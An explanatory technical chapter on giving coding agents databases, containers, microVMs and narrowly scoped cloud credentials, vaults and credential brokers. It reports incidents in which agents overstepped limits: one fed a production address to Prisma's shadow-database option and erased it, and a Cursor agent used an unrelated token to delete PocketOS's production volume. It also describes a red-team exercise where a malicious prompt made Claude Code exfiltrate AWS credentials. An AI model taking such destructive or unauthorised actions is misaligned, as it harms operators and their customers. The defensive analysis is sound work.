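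## Databases, containers and other services a program needs

The invoicing application can build without errors and still not work. The code that records where a PDF is stored contains a database command, which the build treats as text and does not check. The agent has to run the command against a database to find out whether it works.

A service dependency is another running system that a program needs in order to run or be tested. Integration tests check that the parts of an application work together, so the invoicing backend's tests need PostgreSQL and somewhere to store files. The only real way to test a schema migration, the script that changes the database's tables, is to run it. Debugging often means recreating the state the services were in when a customer had a problem.

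Research gives little idea of how many projects have tests like this. Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) say in *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* that work on building test environments automatically has mostly dealt with single containers that run an existing test suite. They gave a language model the code of three applications that each needed several services, but not the developers' own deployment files. The model worked out the services, ports and databases, and all three applications ran, though one needed a newer version of Rust. But the model consistently left out the network rules that keep some services from contacting others. Three applications is a very small sample, but the result suggests that agents can often set up the services themselves.

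### Five places to test a schema change

Suppose the invoicing agent's migration adds a required column, `pdf_path`, to the table of invoices. The agent could test it in five settings:

| Setting | What it reproduces | Authority it requires | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock: test code that returns prepared answers | Only what the test's author expected | Nothing beyond running the tests | A misspelled column name, because no database runs the command |
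| Emulator or lightweight substitute, such as SQLite in place of PostgreSQL | Most ordinary database commands | Write access to one local file | A path too long for the column, because SQLite ignores length limits that PostgreSQL enforces |
| Disposable database: a new PostgreSQL server for this test | PostgreSQL itself, with invented data or none | Permission to start a server, and full control of it | Existing invoices with no path, because PostgreSQL adds a required column to an empty table but refuses if the table has rows |
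| Shared staging system: a copy of the application that the whole team uses | All the services together, with fairly realistic data | Network access, and an account that can alter tables colleagues rely on | A migration that locks the table for a second on staging and for minutes in production |
| Production | Everything, as it is at that moment | An account that can alter or delete customers' data | A failure that occurs only under the load at the end of the month |

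The more realistic settings generally require more authority, except for the disposable database. It runs the same software as production, but an agent with full control of it can destroy only invented data. The team can also prevent the fault in the table by adding a few old invoices before the migration runs.

A cloud storage bucket is hard to copy because an emulator may accept an upload that the real bucket's permissions would block. Testing those permissions requires a key to the company's cloud account.

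### Why access to a container daemon is dangerous

Developers usually start a disposable PostgreSQL server in a container. With the Testcontainers library, a test starts the database itself and deletes it afterwards. To do so, it sends a request to the container daemon, a background program that creates and runs containers. The request goes through a socket, a special file that programs use to exchange messages.

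Docker's daemon normally runs as root, the account with full control of the machine. Users can ordinarily have it share a host folder with a container, and that folder can be the host's entire disk. Docker therefore advises letting only trusted users control the daemon. Like Hardy's compiler, the daemon can become a confused deputy, because it uses root's authority for any program that can reach its socket. Putting an agent in a container gives little protection if the host's Docker socket is also available inside that container.

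An early, experimental version of Docker's agent sandbox offered this arrangement as an option. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warned that the agent could control every container on the host, including those it hadn't created, and advised users to choose the option only if they fully trusted the code.

Hiding the socket removes the danger, but it also stops the tests from starting their database. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents on GitHub's CI service, hides the socket by default, according to GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration*. An agent there can use the host's compilers and language tools but can't start PostgreSQL with Testcontainers.

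A team can instead run a second daemon inside a container, a setup called Docker-in-Docker. The agent then doesn't control the host's daemon, but the container usually has to be privileged, so it runs on the host's kernel without most of the usual restrictions. GitHub's *Self-Hosted Runners* requires a privileged container for this setup on Kubernetes. Forgejo's *Utilizing Docker within Actions* warns that CI jobs sharing the inner daemon can see and interfere with each other's containers.

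A Docker daemon can also run without root. Cloudflare's sandboxes support this mode, but it rules out privileged containers and some of Docker's network isolation, which certain test setups need.

### A small virtual machine for each agent

Docker's current sandboxes give each agent a lightweight virtual machine (a microVM) with its own Docker daemon. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent can act as root inside the machine and start any container, because the design relies on the boundary around the machine rather than on restrictions within it. A proxy on the host checks outgoing connections. Deleting the sandbox deletes the virtual machine and everything stored in it.

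Tuist, a company that makes developer tools, used the same reasoning for its CI system. It accepted a privileged Docker-in-Docker container because each runner already ran inside a microVM.

GitHub Agentic Workflows added Docker Sandboxes as an option in July 2026. Docker (2026) demonstrated the combination on a small Java service that registers users. The service was supposed to treat email addresses as the same if they differed only in capital letters. It relied on PostgreSQL to reject duplicates, but PostgreSQL's check distinguishes capitals, and the demonstration's author had left this bug in deliberately. The run had five stages:

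1. A GitHub-hosted machine started the microVM, with the agent and a private Docker daemon inside.
2. The agent ran the existing tests. The daemon started one container for the Java build tool and another for PostgreSQL, and the tests passed.
3. The agent added a test that registered two addresses differing only in capitals. The test failed and exposed the bug.
4. The agent changed one line so that the service converted each address to a standard form before saving it. All the tests then passed.
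5. A separate job outside the sandbox opened a draft pull request, a proposed change for a person to review. This job accepted changes only to files under `src/`.

In the second stage, the build container received the daemon's socket. On a developer's laptop, this would have given the container control of the host, but here the socket connected only to the private daemon.

The run took 11 minutes and 16 seconds. It showed that the setup worked on an ordinary hosted machine, but it provides little evidence of the agent's skill, because the instructions told the agent which test to write. Using the real database also mattered, because a mock would have caught the bug only if its author had already thought of capitalization, and a substitute such as MySQL, which ignores case by default, would have hidden it.

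The rule about `src/` would be too strict for the invoicing task, which also changes `package.json`, the lockfiles and the Terraform files. A team would have to allow changes to those files and review them carefully.

MicroVMs also use more memory and disk space than containers. Docker's *Architecture* explains that every sandbox runs a virtual machine and a daemon, and that sandboxes don't share downloaded images. Ten agents testing against PostgreSQL in separate sandboxes therefore store ten copies of its image. If a sandbox has no network access, its copy must be loaded in advance.

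A private daemon helps only with services the agent can start for itself. If the developer's PostgreSQL server already runs on the laptop, somebody has to decide whether the agent may connect to it. Docker lets users allow the connection through the network policy. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* always allows connections to `host.docker.internal`, Docker's name for the host, and users can't remove that entry. agents-sandbox's *Isolation and Security* describes a design that permanently blocks the host's network, so a team has to declare each database as a companion container. This is the safest of the three for a laptop with other databases on it, although agents-sandbox leaves internet access fully open.

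### Tools that stay outside the boundary

Many agents get extra tools from MCP servers, programs that follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. An MCP server for PostgreSQL, for example, might let the model list tables and run queries. Some of these servers run on the user's computer.

Claude Cowork originally ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine, but Anthropic moved them to the host. Servers inside the virtual machine were harder to audit, updates to the virtual machine could break their dependencies, and any server that used a local database had to run on the host anyway. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user installs, and company administrators decide which to allow.

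Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine because, when the loop ran inside, Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Now Claude can still respond and help find the problem, while the code it writes continues to run inside the machine.

Once an MCP server runs on the host, the virtual machine no longer limits what it can do. The authority the agent gains depends on the server's tools and the database account they use. A server that can only look up an invoice by number adds little, while one that runs any command with an administrator's password gives the agent full access to the database. Anthropic similarly notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production.

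Docker Sandboxes have the same exception. Local MCP servers run on the host, and if one starts a container, it uses the host's daemon. Docker passes requests to these servers through a gateway that can check each request against a company's policy, so the protection depends on the quality of that policy.

### A production database in the wrong setting

In July 2026, a coding agent erased the production database of a personal website. The developer described it on Reddit, and the details are in a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

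The database was on Supabase, a hosting service for PostgreSQL. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to it and let the agent run commands and fix problems with the schema and content on its own. While reworking the site's comparison pages, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the Prisma database toolkit that compares two versions of a schema.

To make the comparison, Prisma may need a shadow database, a scratch database where it replays the project's migrations to see what tables they produce. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, explains that Prisma usually creates and deletes this database itself. Hosting services often don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of a shadow database. Prisma erases whatever database is at that address at the start of every run, without asking for confirmation.

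Several conditions had to coincide:

- The agent had the production database's address and a login that could delete its tables.
- It entered that address in the `--shadow-database-url` option.
- Prisma accepted the address. Prisma warns users not to use the same one for the main and shadow databases, but this is only a line in the documentation.
- No person or permission rule stopped the command.

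Prisma emptied the database and began rebuilding it from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, including those for users, reviews and nearly 130 records about tools. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, disappeared because the old migrations had never included them. The agent then noticed the damage and told the developer that it was responsible.

Backups restored only part of the data. The developer could recover much of the rest from other sources but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, the developer eventually recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

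Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The command is also consistent with the agent having misunderstood what Prisma does with a shadow database.

An approval prompt might not have helped, because a command called `diff` sounds read-only. The person approving it would have had to know that Prisma erases shadow databases and also recognize the address. Antipov recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default, and confirmation for dangerous commands. Read-only access would have been the most dependable protection, because PostgreSQL would have refused to delete the tables whatever the agent typed. The agent needed to change a schema, but it could have done so on a disposable copy and left the final migration to the developer.

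A microVM alone wouldn't have prevented the loss. Even when Docker gives an agent a private clone of a repository, the agent can read the original folder, including files that Git ignores. These often include `.env`, where many developers keep database addresses and passwords. A production login found there would also work from inside the virtual machine if the network policy allowed the connection.

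Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no reset command, according to Madden. This removes one risk, but an agent with the same login could still delete the tables directly. *Critical Bug Report*, a post by a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes another Supabase database that an agent emptied while trying to fix an administrator's access. The only explanation of the cause came from the model, so it is weak evidence.

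### Realistic data without real customers

Some faults depend on the records in a database. In Docker's demonstration, the agent's fix converted new email addresses to a standard form and passed every test. But a live service would already contain addresses saved with capitals, and PostgreSQL would let the same person register again under the standard form. The tests could not reveal this because they included no old accounts.

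A copy of the production database would be the most realistic test data, but the invoicing company's copy would include customers' names, addresses and bank details. As with Roy's source files, anything the agent reads also reaches the model's provider, even if the agent runs inside a virtual machine. Privacy law or the company's contracts may also forbid using the records this way.

Synthetic data avoids the problem and is good enough for many purposes. Anthropic, for example, recommends trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first. But synthetic records vary only in the ways their author, or the program that generated them, provided for.

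Masking replaces the identifying details in real records, which can also remove the details that cause faults. If a masking program turns every email address into something like `user1@example.com`, the addresses no longer trigger the problem with capitals. If it replaces customers' names with common English ones, tests won't reveal that the PDF library's font lacks an accented letter. If it randomizes amounts, they may no longer add up to the invoice total. A more careful program can preserve these patterns, but preserving more of them makes customers easier to recognize, since a company that receives one enormous invoice every March may be identifiable without its name.

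For a schema change, the agent may need only facts about the data, such as how many invoices have no PDF or how long the longest customer name is. A developer can get these numbers from production with a read-only account and give them to the agent. The company could also run the migration on a full copy of the database that the agent can't access and return only the result, much like Roy's trusted build service. The company would have to filter the error messages, because PostgreSQL normally includes the email address in the error when it rejects a duplicate.

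## Why cloud credentials allow more than the task requires

The invoicing agent needs a credential for the company's cloud account to test the new bucket permission, which is one small change to what the backend may do. A credential that allows only that change is possible but unusual, because providers, deployment tools and working habits all favor broader ones.

### Tokens, roles and policies

Many cloud services identify a program by its bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever sends it. The service checks that the token is genuine and looks up what it allows, but can't determine how the sender got it. A token that a developer made for a deployment script also works for an agent that finds it in a file. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, programs sign each request with a secret key instead of sending the key, but anyone with a copy of the key can sign requests too.

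Some providers limit each token with scopes, which are named permissions such as "read issues". In AWS, a program takes on a role for a limited time, called a session. Policies attached to the role list the operations the program may perform and the resources it may use. For example, a policy might allow `s3:PutObject`, which saves a file in S3, Amazon's storage service, but only in the bucket `invoice-files`. AWS refuses any operation that the policies don't allow.

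### How AWS decides what a session may do

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes two further kinds of policy that can narrow a role. A permissions boundary sets the most that the role's own policy can grant, and grants nothing itself. A session policy is an optional extra limit that a program can pass when it starts a session. In simplified form, the rule is

effective permissions = what the role policy, the boundary and the session policy all allow − whatever any policy explicitly denies.

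Suppose the invoicing company runs Terraform under a role called `deploy`:

- The role policy allows it to manage storage and servers and to edit the permissions of the application's roles.
- The boundary allows storage and role editing, but not servers.
- The session policy for this task allows reading any bucket and editing one role, `invoice-backend`, which the backend runs under.
- An explicit denial protects the bucket that holds the audit logs.

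| What the agent tries | Role policy | Boundary | Session policy | Explicit denial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let `invoice-backend` save files in the bucket | Allows | Allows | Allows | None | Allowed |
| Give `invoice-reports` the same permission | Allows | Allows | Doesn't allow | None | Refused |
| Start a server | Allows | Doesn't allow | Doesn't allow | None | Refused |
| Read the audit logs | Allows | Allows | Allows | Applies | Refused |

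The PDF export can still fail after the first change succeeds. When the backend uploads a file, AWS checks the backend's own role. If the company encrypts the bucket through AWS's key service, S3 requests a key from that service on the backend's behalf, and the backend's role must allow that request too. Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) point out in *IAM Policy Autopilot* that the application's code contains no call to the key service, so a developer would not see from the code that the permission is needed. The invoicing agent would probably discover the missing permission from a failed upload. It could then add it, unless the backend's role has a permissions boundary that covers only storage. In that case, a person would have to widen the boundary first.

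The simplified rule has exceptions. Organizations can set limits across all their accounts that narrow permissions further. Some resources also have their own policies. According to AWS (2025), if such a policy names the session directly, it can allow a request that the boundary and session policy don't mention. An explicit denial still blocks the request, so a company that must keep an agent out of a bucket should explicitly deny access rather than just leave the bucket off the list of allowed resources.

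Session policies are optional, so an agent that can start its own sessions can leave the policy out. Something other than the agent, such as a credential broker, has to start the session and give the agent only the resulting credentials.

### What keeps grants broad

Some providers offer few ways to limit what a credential can access. *Public API*, from the hosting company Railway, lists three types of token for customers. An account token gives access to everything the user has, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one environment of one project, such as staging. None is specifically for one kind of operation, such as changing a web address.

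Even AWS can't limit every operation to one resource. For example, permission to list an account's buckets covers all of them, because the operation applies to the whole account. A role that creates resources is also hard to restrict, because the policy's author may have to write the rule before the new resource has a name. A rule that covers every name beginning with `invoice-` helps if everyone follows the naming convention.

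Sharing a role between jobs also widens it, because the role must include every permission that any of the jobs needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes a task-list application with five functions that use the same database table. They shared a policy with six permissions, although each needed only one. The function that listed tasks could therefore also delete them. A role shared by a coding agent's successive tasks grows in the same way, unless someone removes permissions after each task.

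Deployment tools need broad permissions for a different reason. If a developer deletes a bucket from the Terraform files, Terraform has to delete the real bucket. Its role therefore needs permission to create, change and delete everything it manages, even when the only change is one line about the backend. A team can use a narrower session for that one change, but it has to know beforehand which resources Terraform will touch. Sometimes deployment permissions also end up in the running application. In one of Yeboah-Duako and Datta's cases, permissions for AWS's deployment service made up 517 of the 570 permissions granted across an application's functions.

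Writing narrow policies is also tedious. AWS has over 20,000 operations across more than 400 services, according to Filieri and colleagues, who work there. It offers 1,473 ready-made policies, but these cover common situations and usually allow more than a particular application needs. Filieri and colleagues say developers often attach an administrator policy instead and put off narrowing it indefinitely. They also found that language models asked to write a policy leave out needed permissions, as in the AuthBench tests, and invent conditions that AWS doesn't have.

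### Permission to create roles

A new part of an application often needs its own role. AWS gives the example of a server that needs permission to report its logs. Central administrators used to create many of these roles, which made developers wait. If developers or their agents create the roles themselves, they also choose what the roles allow.

An agent that can create roles and attach policies to them can therefore grant permissions. Without further limits, it can create an administrator role and then use that role or run code under it. Permission to edit an existing role is nearly as powerful. In the invoicing example, the session policy restricts the agent to editing `invoice-backend`, but the agent could give that role the right to read every bucket as easily as the right to save PDFs.

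A permissions boundary can limit this. In AWS's example, an administrator named María wants Zhang to be able to create user accounts, but not administrators. She writes a boundary for the new users. Zhang's own permissions let him create a user only if he attaches that boundary, and prevent him from editing or removing it. When Zhang tries to create a user named Nikhil with full access to AWS's permission system but forgets the boundary, AWS rejects the request. The request succeeds once he attaches it. Nikhil can then change his own password but can't create users, even though his policy grants "full access".

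Zhang can't use S3 himself, but he can still create a user who can, and AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting him with S3. An agent can likewise cause harm through any permission its boundary lets new roles have. The invoicing agent's session may not let it read customers' files, but it can have the backend read them if it can give the backend that permission and deploy new backend code. The company should choose the boundary for application roles as though the agent itself held every permission the boundary allows.

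AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* describes a similar arrangement for deployments. Developers can create roles only through CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, and only with names that start with `app/`. A boundary prevents developers from using those roles to gain more access. This works well for applications that resemble earlier ones, but developers have to wait for an administrator the first time an application needs a service outside the boundary.

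### How much permission goes unused

Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured excess permissions in 789 open-source applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. Their tool finds the AWS operations the code calls, works out which permissions they require, and compares these with the application's policies. They found unneeded permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

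The averages were much further apart, at 683 permissions granted and 2.4 needed. Most of that difference comes from wildcards such as `s3:*`, which allows every S3 operation. The 184 applications that used wildcards averaged 2,878 permissions, compared with 15 for the rest. More worryingly, 93 applications had permissions that could help an intruder gain further access, but only 19 needed them.

The tool can wrongly mark a needed permission as unneeded, because it misses calls made through some third-party libraries. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested the narrower policies on 31 functions. In a local imitation of AWS, 29 behaved as before. On AWS itself, only 21 did, mainly because one application wouldn't deploy there. They traced only one failure to a permission the tool had wrongly removed. The bigger uncertainty is whether companies' private applications resemble public projects on GitHub.

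Build pipelines also grant excess permissions. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) examined 12,915 jobs from popular projects that use GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service, and estimated that 46.3% had more permissions than they needed. GitHub gives each job a token that all its steps share. If one step needs permission to comment on a proposed change, an earlier step that only needs to read the list of changed files can therefore approve the change, because the same permission covers commenting and approving.

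They also ran 39 of the jobs they had judged to have excessive permissions and recorded which permissions each step used. In 38, at least one step didn't use all the job's permissions. The number fell to 14 when they ignored permissions to read what was already public, so much of the excess in the larger count could do little harm in a public repository.

Policies seem to grant unlimited access only rarely. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) found that policies in Terraform code very rarely allowed every operation, and only 10 of the 789 Lambda applications did so. Overly broad policies usually grant access to a whole service when the application needs only one or two operations. None of these studies measured the credentials that coding agents hold, which could be broader, since an agent often uses a developer's access.

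### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies and kept its production database on Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the loss of the database to April 24, 2026. Crane, PocketOS's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the staging environment when the agent found that a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage behind a Railway service.

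An agent at PocketOS needed a token to delete a volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. Nobody at the company knew that the token could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the production volume with a single request, which took nine seconds. The project had written rules against destructive actions, but no control enforced them. The agent said afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

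Crane blames Railway for giving every token full power and says customers couldn't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes part of this. He writes that narrower tokens existed but that this one could access the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

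Both seem to be partly right. PocketOS could have made a token for only the staging environment, which would not have reached the production volume. But PocketOS wanted to manage its services' domains, presumably including production's. Since Railway's tokens differ mainly in which resources they reach, a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the database. A token that could only change domains could not have done so, wherever it was stored.

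The accounts of the backups also differ. Crane says Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion removed them too. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, and the company restored it while its clients' customers were arriving to collect cars that nobody had a record of. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

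Railway's dashboard already delayed the permanent deletion of a volume by 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface and also delays the deletion of backups.

### Narrower credentials and unfamiliar tasks

**Short-lived sessions** would have helped PocketOS if the domain token had expired before the agent found it. They don't limit what an agent can do while a session is valid, and the incident took nine seconds, which is shorter than any practical session. If a new task takes longer than expected, the session can also end halfway through a Terraform run and may leave only some of the changes applied.

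A team can register a GitHub App, an identity for a program, whose access tokens last one hour. As Parkinson and colleagues explain, the team can restrict each token to named repositories and permissions. A token that can write to the invoicing repository is enough for the PDF export, but if a bug turns out to come from a shared library in another repository, someone has to issue a token with wider access.

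With **separate accounts**, each environment has its own cloud account, so a credential for the test account has no access to production unless someone deliberately connects the two. Nobody has to predict which operations the agent will need, so this approach suits unfamiliar tasks better than a detailed policy does. The invoicing company could let the agent administer an account that contains only test resources. The agent could apply the bucket change there and check whether an upload works, and a developer would then apply the same Terraform files to production.

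The test account has to resemble production closely enough for that result to predict what happens after deployment. If only the production bucket uses the company's encryption key, the agent's version will pass its test and fail once deployed. The agent can't investigate that failure in the test account as it stands, so someone has to either copy the production settings into it or give the agent some access to production. Separate accounts also offer little protection if a production credential is stored on the machine where the agent does its test work, as the PocketOS token was.

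Read-only access to production is a reasonable start for investigating a problem. The agent can compare the two buckets' settings and often preview a Terraform change, but it can't make repairs. Read-only access can also allow too much, because AWS's ready-made read-only policy for S3 lets its holder read the files in every bucket, including customers' documents. An agent that has to compare settings needs a policy that excludes the files' contents.

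**Deletion delays** let the agent go ahead but leave time to reverse the result, so nobody has to know what the task requires. But they cover only the operations the provider thought of. Railway delays the deletion of a volume, but a program can also connect to the database on it and delete the tables. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's support forum, docrocket-mad asked for help after doing this. A reply explained that the safeguards in the PocketOS case didn't apply and that Railway could do nothing without backups. A delay also can't reverse a leak of customers' data.

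AWS's Access Analyzer can generate a policy from logs of a role's recent activity, but *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that such a policy might be too strict. A policy that allowed only the exact requests in the logs would block access to any file whose name was not in them.

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an AWS tool that tries to avoid this. It keeps the structure of the existing policy and narrows each entry only as far as the logs and that structure permit. In the paper's example, teaching assistants can at first perform any S3 operation starting with `Get` on a course's files. The logs show them only downloading files from folders under `fall/`, so the tool allows downloads from anywhere under `fall/`, which covers a new student's homework. In tests on real AWS roles, the narrowed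 policies also allowed requests that the researchers had withheld from the tool.

However, those held-back requests came from the same roles' existing work. When the spring term starts, the teaching assistants' policy will refuse their requests. Moazen and colleagues found the same limitation in build pipelines. One widely used GitHub action reads pull requests when a pull request starts the job, but needs no permissions when a push starts it. A policy learned only from pushes would block that read the first time a pull request starts the job.

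Generating the policy from code requires no record of past activity. Filieri and colleagues' tool reads an application's source files and lists the permissions its AWS calls need, including indirect ones such as access to the encryption key. Its policies were sufficient for 9 of 10 small test applications and for 11 of the 12 request handlers in a larger chatbot. The tool would suit the invoicing backend, because the agent could run it on the PDF code before anyone had used the feature. But it doesn't work out which bucket the code uses, so a person still has to narrow the policy from all buckets to one. The policy also leaves out the permissions the agent itself needs to deploy the application or find out why it fails, because those don't appear in the application's code.

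## Secret managers and credential brokers

A team has to store even a narrow credential somewhere and let the agent's programs use it. This creates two separate risks. The agent could learn the secret, meaning that the key or password reaches the model or the code the agent runs. It could also misuse the access the secret grants, even without seeing the secret.

At PocketOS, the agent read a token in a file and used it to delete a volume. If a proxy had held the token and attached it to every request to Railway, the agent could not have read the token, but it could still have deleted the volume.

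A secret that an agent has seen is dangerous mainly because copies of it spread. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a key pasted into a prompt can end up in conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages. Each copy works until someone revokes the key.

The common designs differ much more on the first risk than on the second:

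| Where the secret is | Can the agent learn it? | What limits its use? |
|---|---|---|
| In an environment variable or file in the sandbox | Yes | The credential's own permissions |
| In a vault that returns it on request | Yes, if the agent can make the request | The credential's own permissions |
| In a vault that creates a temporary credential for each request | Yes, but it soon expires | The credential's own permissions, until it expires |
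| Nowhere permanent, because the platform identifies the program and a service issues a temporary credential | Yes, but it soon expires | The credential's own permissions, until it expires |
| With a broker outside the sandbox | Normally not | The credential's own permissions and the broker's rules |

### Environment variables and files

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts. Most command-line tools can read their keys from one, which makes it the easiest place to put a secret. If the agent's shell has a key, the build scripts and tests it starts normally receive the key too, and so do the libraries they load.

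Dodds (2026), in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, lists four places where engineers' keys tend to be: `.env` files, MCP server settings, chats where someone pasted a token, and shell history. Dodds writes for Kody, a product that keeps keys away from agents, and gives no figures for how often keys are found in each place.

In February 2026, Anthropic tested this risk in an internal security exercise. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like ordinary work. Claude read the employee's AWS credentials from their usual file and sent them to an outside server. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

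The 96% figure measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general. Anthropic concludes that defenses inside the model had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. It says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Only limits on the environment would have helped, by blocking the upload or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

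One way to keep secrets out of reach is to remove them before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, secrets in Codex's cloud version are available only to the setup script. This is enough for downloading a private library, but not for an application that needs a key whenever it runs. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a Python program that calls several language models. Codex can't test it properly without the keys.

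### Vaults and expiring secrets

A secret manager, or vault, stores secrets and checks who is asking for one before returning it. The project's files need to contain only the secret's name. *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now* (Gold, 2026) describes such a setup. When the agent runs a command that needs a key, the command fetches the key from the vault by name, and the key's value normally never enters the model's context.

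This prevents many accidental leaks and lets the team replace a key in one place. It doesn't stop an agent from requesting the secret directly, as Gold acknowledges. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that storing a secret in a secret manager and then injecting it into the environment still exposes it to the agent's code.

HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secret manager, can also create dynamic secrets, which are new credentials made for each request. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains how they expire. For AWS, the process is roughly as follows:

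1. A program asks Vault for access to AWS.
2. Vault creates a new AWS key and a lease, a record of how long the key is valid and whether the program can renew it.
3. The program uses the key and renews the lease if it needs more time.
4. When the lease expires or someone revokes it, Vault deletes the key from AWS.

The program needs a Vault token to make these requests. Revoking that token also revokes every lease created with it, so a team can cancel all the leased credentials an agent obtained during a task in one step. Passwords that Vault only stores have no lease, so revoking the token does not cancel them.

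A dynamic secret can grant as much access as a permanent one. HashiCorp says that each temporary credential has the privileges of the role it is issued for, and that role may be far too broad.

Suppose the invoicing company has 20 GB of customers' invoices in its storage bucket, and someone obtains a leaked credential that can read them all. They can copy 50 MB per second, so copying everything takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds. In one case the credential is a permanent key, and the company notices the leak and revokes the key after 30 days. In the other it is a 15-minute token that leaks 5 minutes after Vault issues it.

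| | Permanent key | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Time for which the leak is useful | 43,200 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Copy all 20 GB of invoices | Possible | Possible |
| Read the invoices added next week | Possible | Impossible |
| Use a copy found in a log the next day | Possible | Impossible |

The token shortens the time a thief has to use it by a factor of 4,320, but the thief still gets every existing invoice. Even a 5-minute token, if stolen as soon as it was issued, would last long enough to copy 15 GB.

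Expiry helps most with copies of a token that someone finds later, in a log or a saved transcript. It helps much less while an attacker still controls the agent, because the agent can request a new token when the old one expires.

### The bootstrap problem

Before a vault returns a secret, it has to check which program is requesting it. If the program proves its identity with a password, that password is another secret that someone has to store. Engineers call this the bootstrap or "secret zero" problem.

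HashiCorp's *Authentication for applications* describes two solutions. In the first, a program that the vault already trusts starts the new program and gives it a login. For a coding agent, the trusted program could be the service that creates the sandbox. HashiCorp splits the login into a RoleID, which works like a username, and a SecretID, which works like a password. In its example, the SecretID works once and expires after 15 minutes if unused. Both limits are optional, and by default a SecretID has unlimited uses.

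Vault can also deliver the SecretID in a wrapper that can be opened only once. If someone else opens it first, the intended program gets an error, and the team knows there has been a leak. An attacker who takes over the trusted program could log in as any program it starts, so HashiCorp recommends delivering the RoleID and the SecretID through different systems.

The second solution is workload identity, in which the platform that runs a program confirms what the program is. The program then needs no stored password. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, an open-source system that does this in two stages. On an AWS machine, it works like this:

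1. A SPIRE helper on the machine obtains an identity document from AWS and sends it to SPIRE's central server.
2. The server checks the document with AWS and gives the helper an identity.
3. A program on the machine asks the helper for an identity of its own.
4. The helper asks the operating system about the program, for example which account it runs under and where its file is.
5. If the details match an entry that an administrator registered, the helper gives the program an identity document to show to other services.

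A laptop usually has no cloud platform to confirm its identity. SPIRE can instead identify the laptop using a key in its security chip or a join token, which is a single-use secret.

Workload identity removes the stored key, but it can easily create ambient authority. On AWS, programs on a machine can get the machine's temporary credentials from a special network address. If the agent's sandbox can reach that address, the agent can use the machine's role without finding any key. Kenney and colleagues therefore tested whether code in their sandbox could reach the AWS and Google versions of this address, and both requests timed out.

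SPIRE's check of individual programs is more precise, but it has a limitation similar to the one Roy encountered with the compiler. If the registered entry specifies only a user account, every command the agent runs under that account receives the same identity.

A credential in or around the sandbox still has to identify the session, so many designs make that credential nearly useless to a thief. For example, OpenAI gives a key to customers who run agents on their own machines. The agent's code can read this key but can only use it to connect the machine to OpenAI's service.

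The session token in Claude Cowork is similarly limited. It has fewer permissions than the user, and Anthropic can revoke it without revoking the user's own credentials, which stay in the host computer's keychain (the operating system's password store).

### How a broker adds the credential

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents in the cloud, includes one. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* gives the example of a key for Notion, a note-taking service:

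1. The developer stores the key in the vault, names the environment variable `NOTION_API_KEY`, and allows the key to go only to `api.notion.com`.
2. The sandbox starts with a meaningless placeholder in that variable.
3. The agent runs a program that reads the variable and puts the placeholder in a request to Notion.
4. As the request leaves the sandbox, a proxy checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real key.
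5. Notion receives an ordinary request and sends back its answer.

If the agent sends the placeholder to any other server, that server receives a useless string. Developers can also restrict the replacement to request headers, where most services expect a key. Anthropic considers this safer because the body of a request often includes text the agent is working with.

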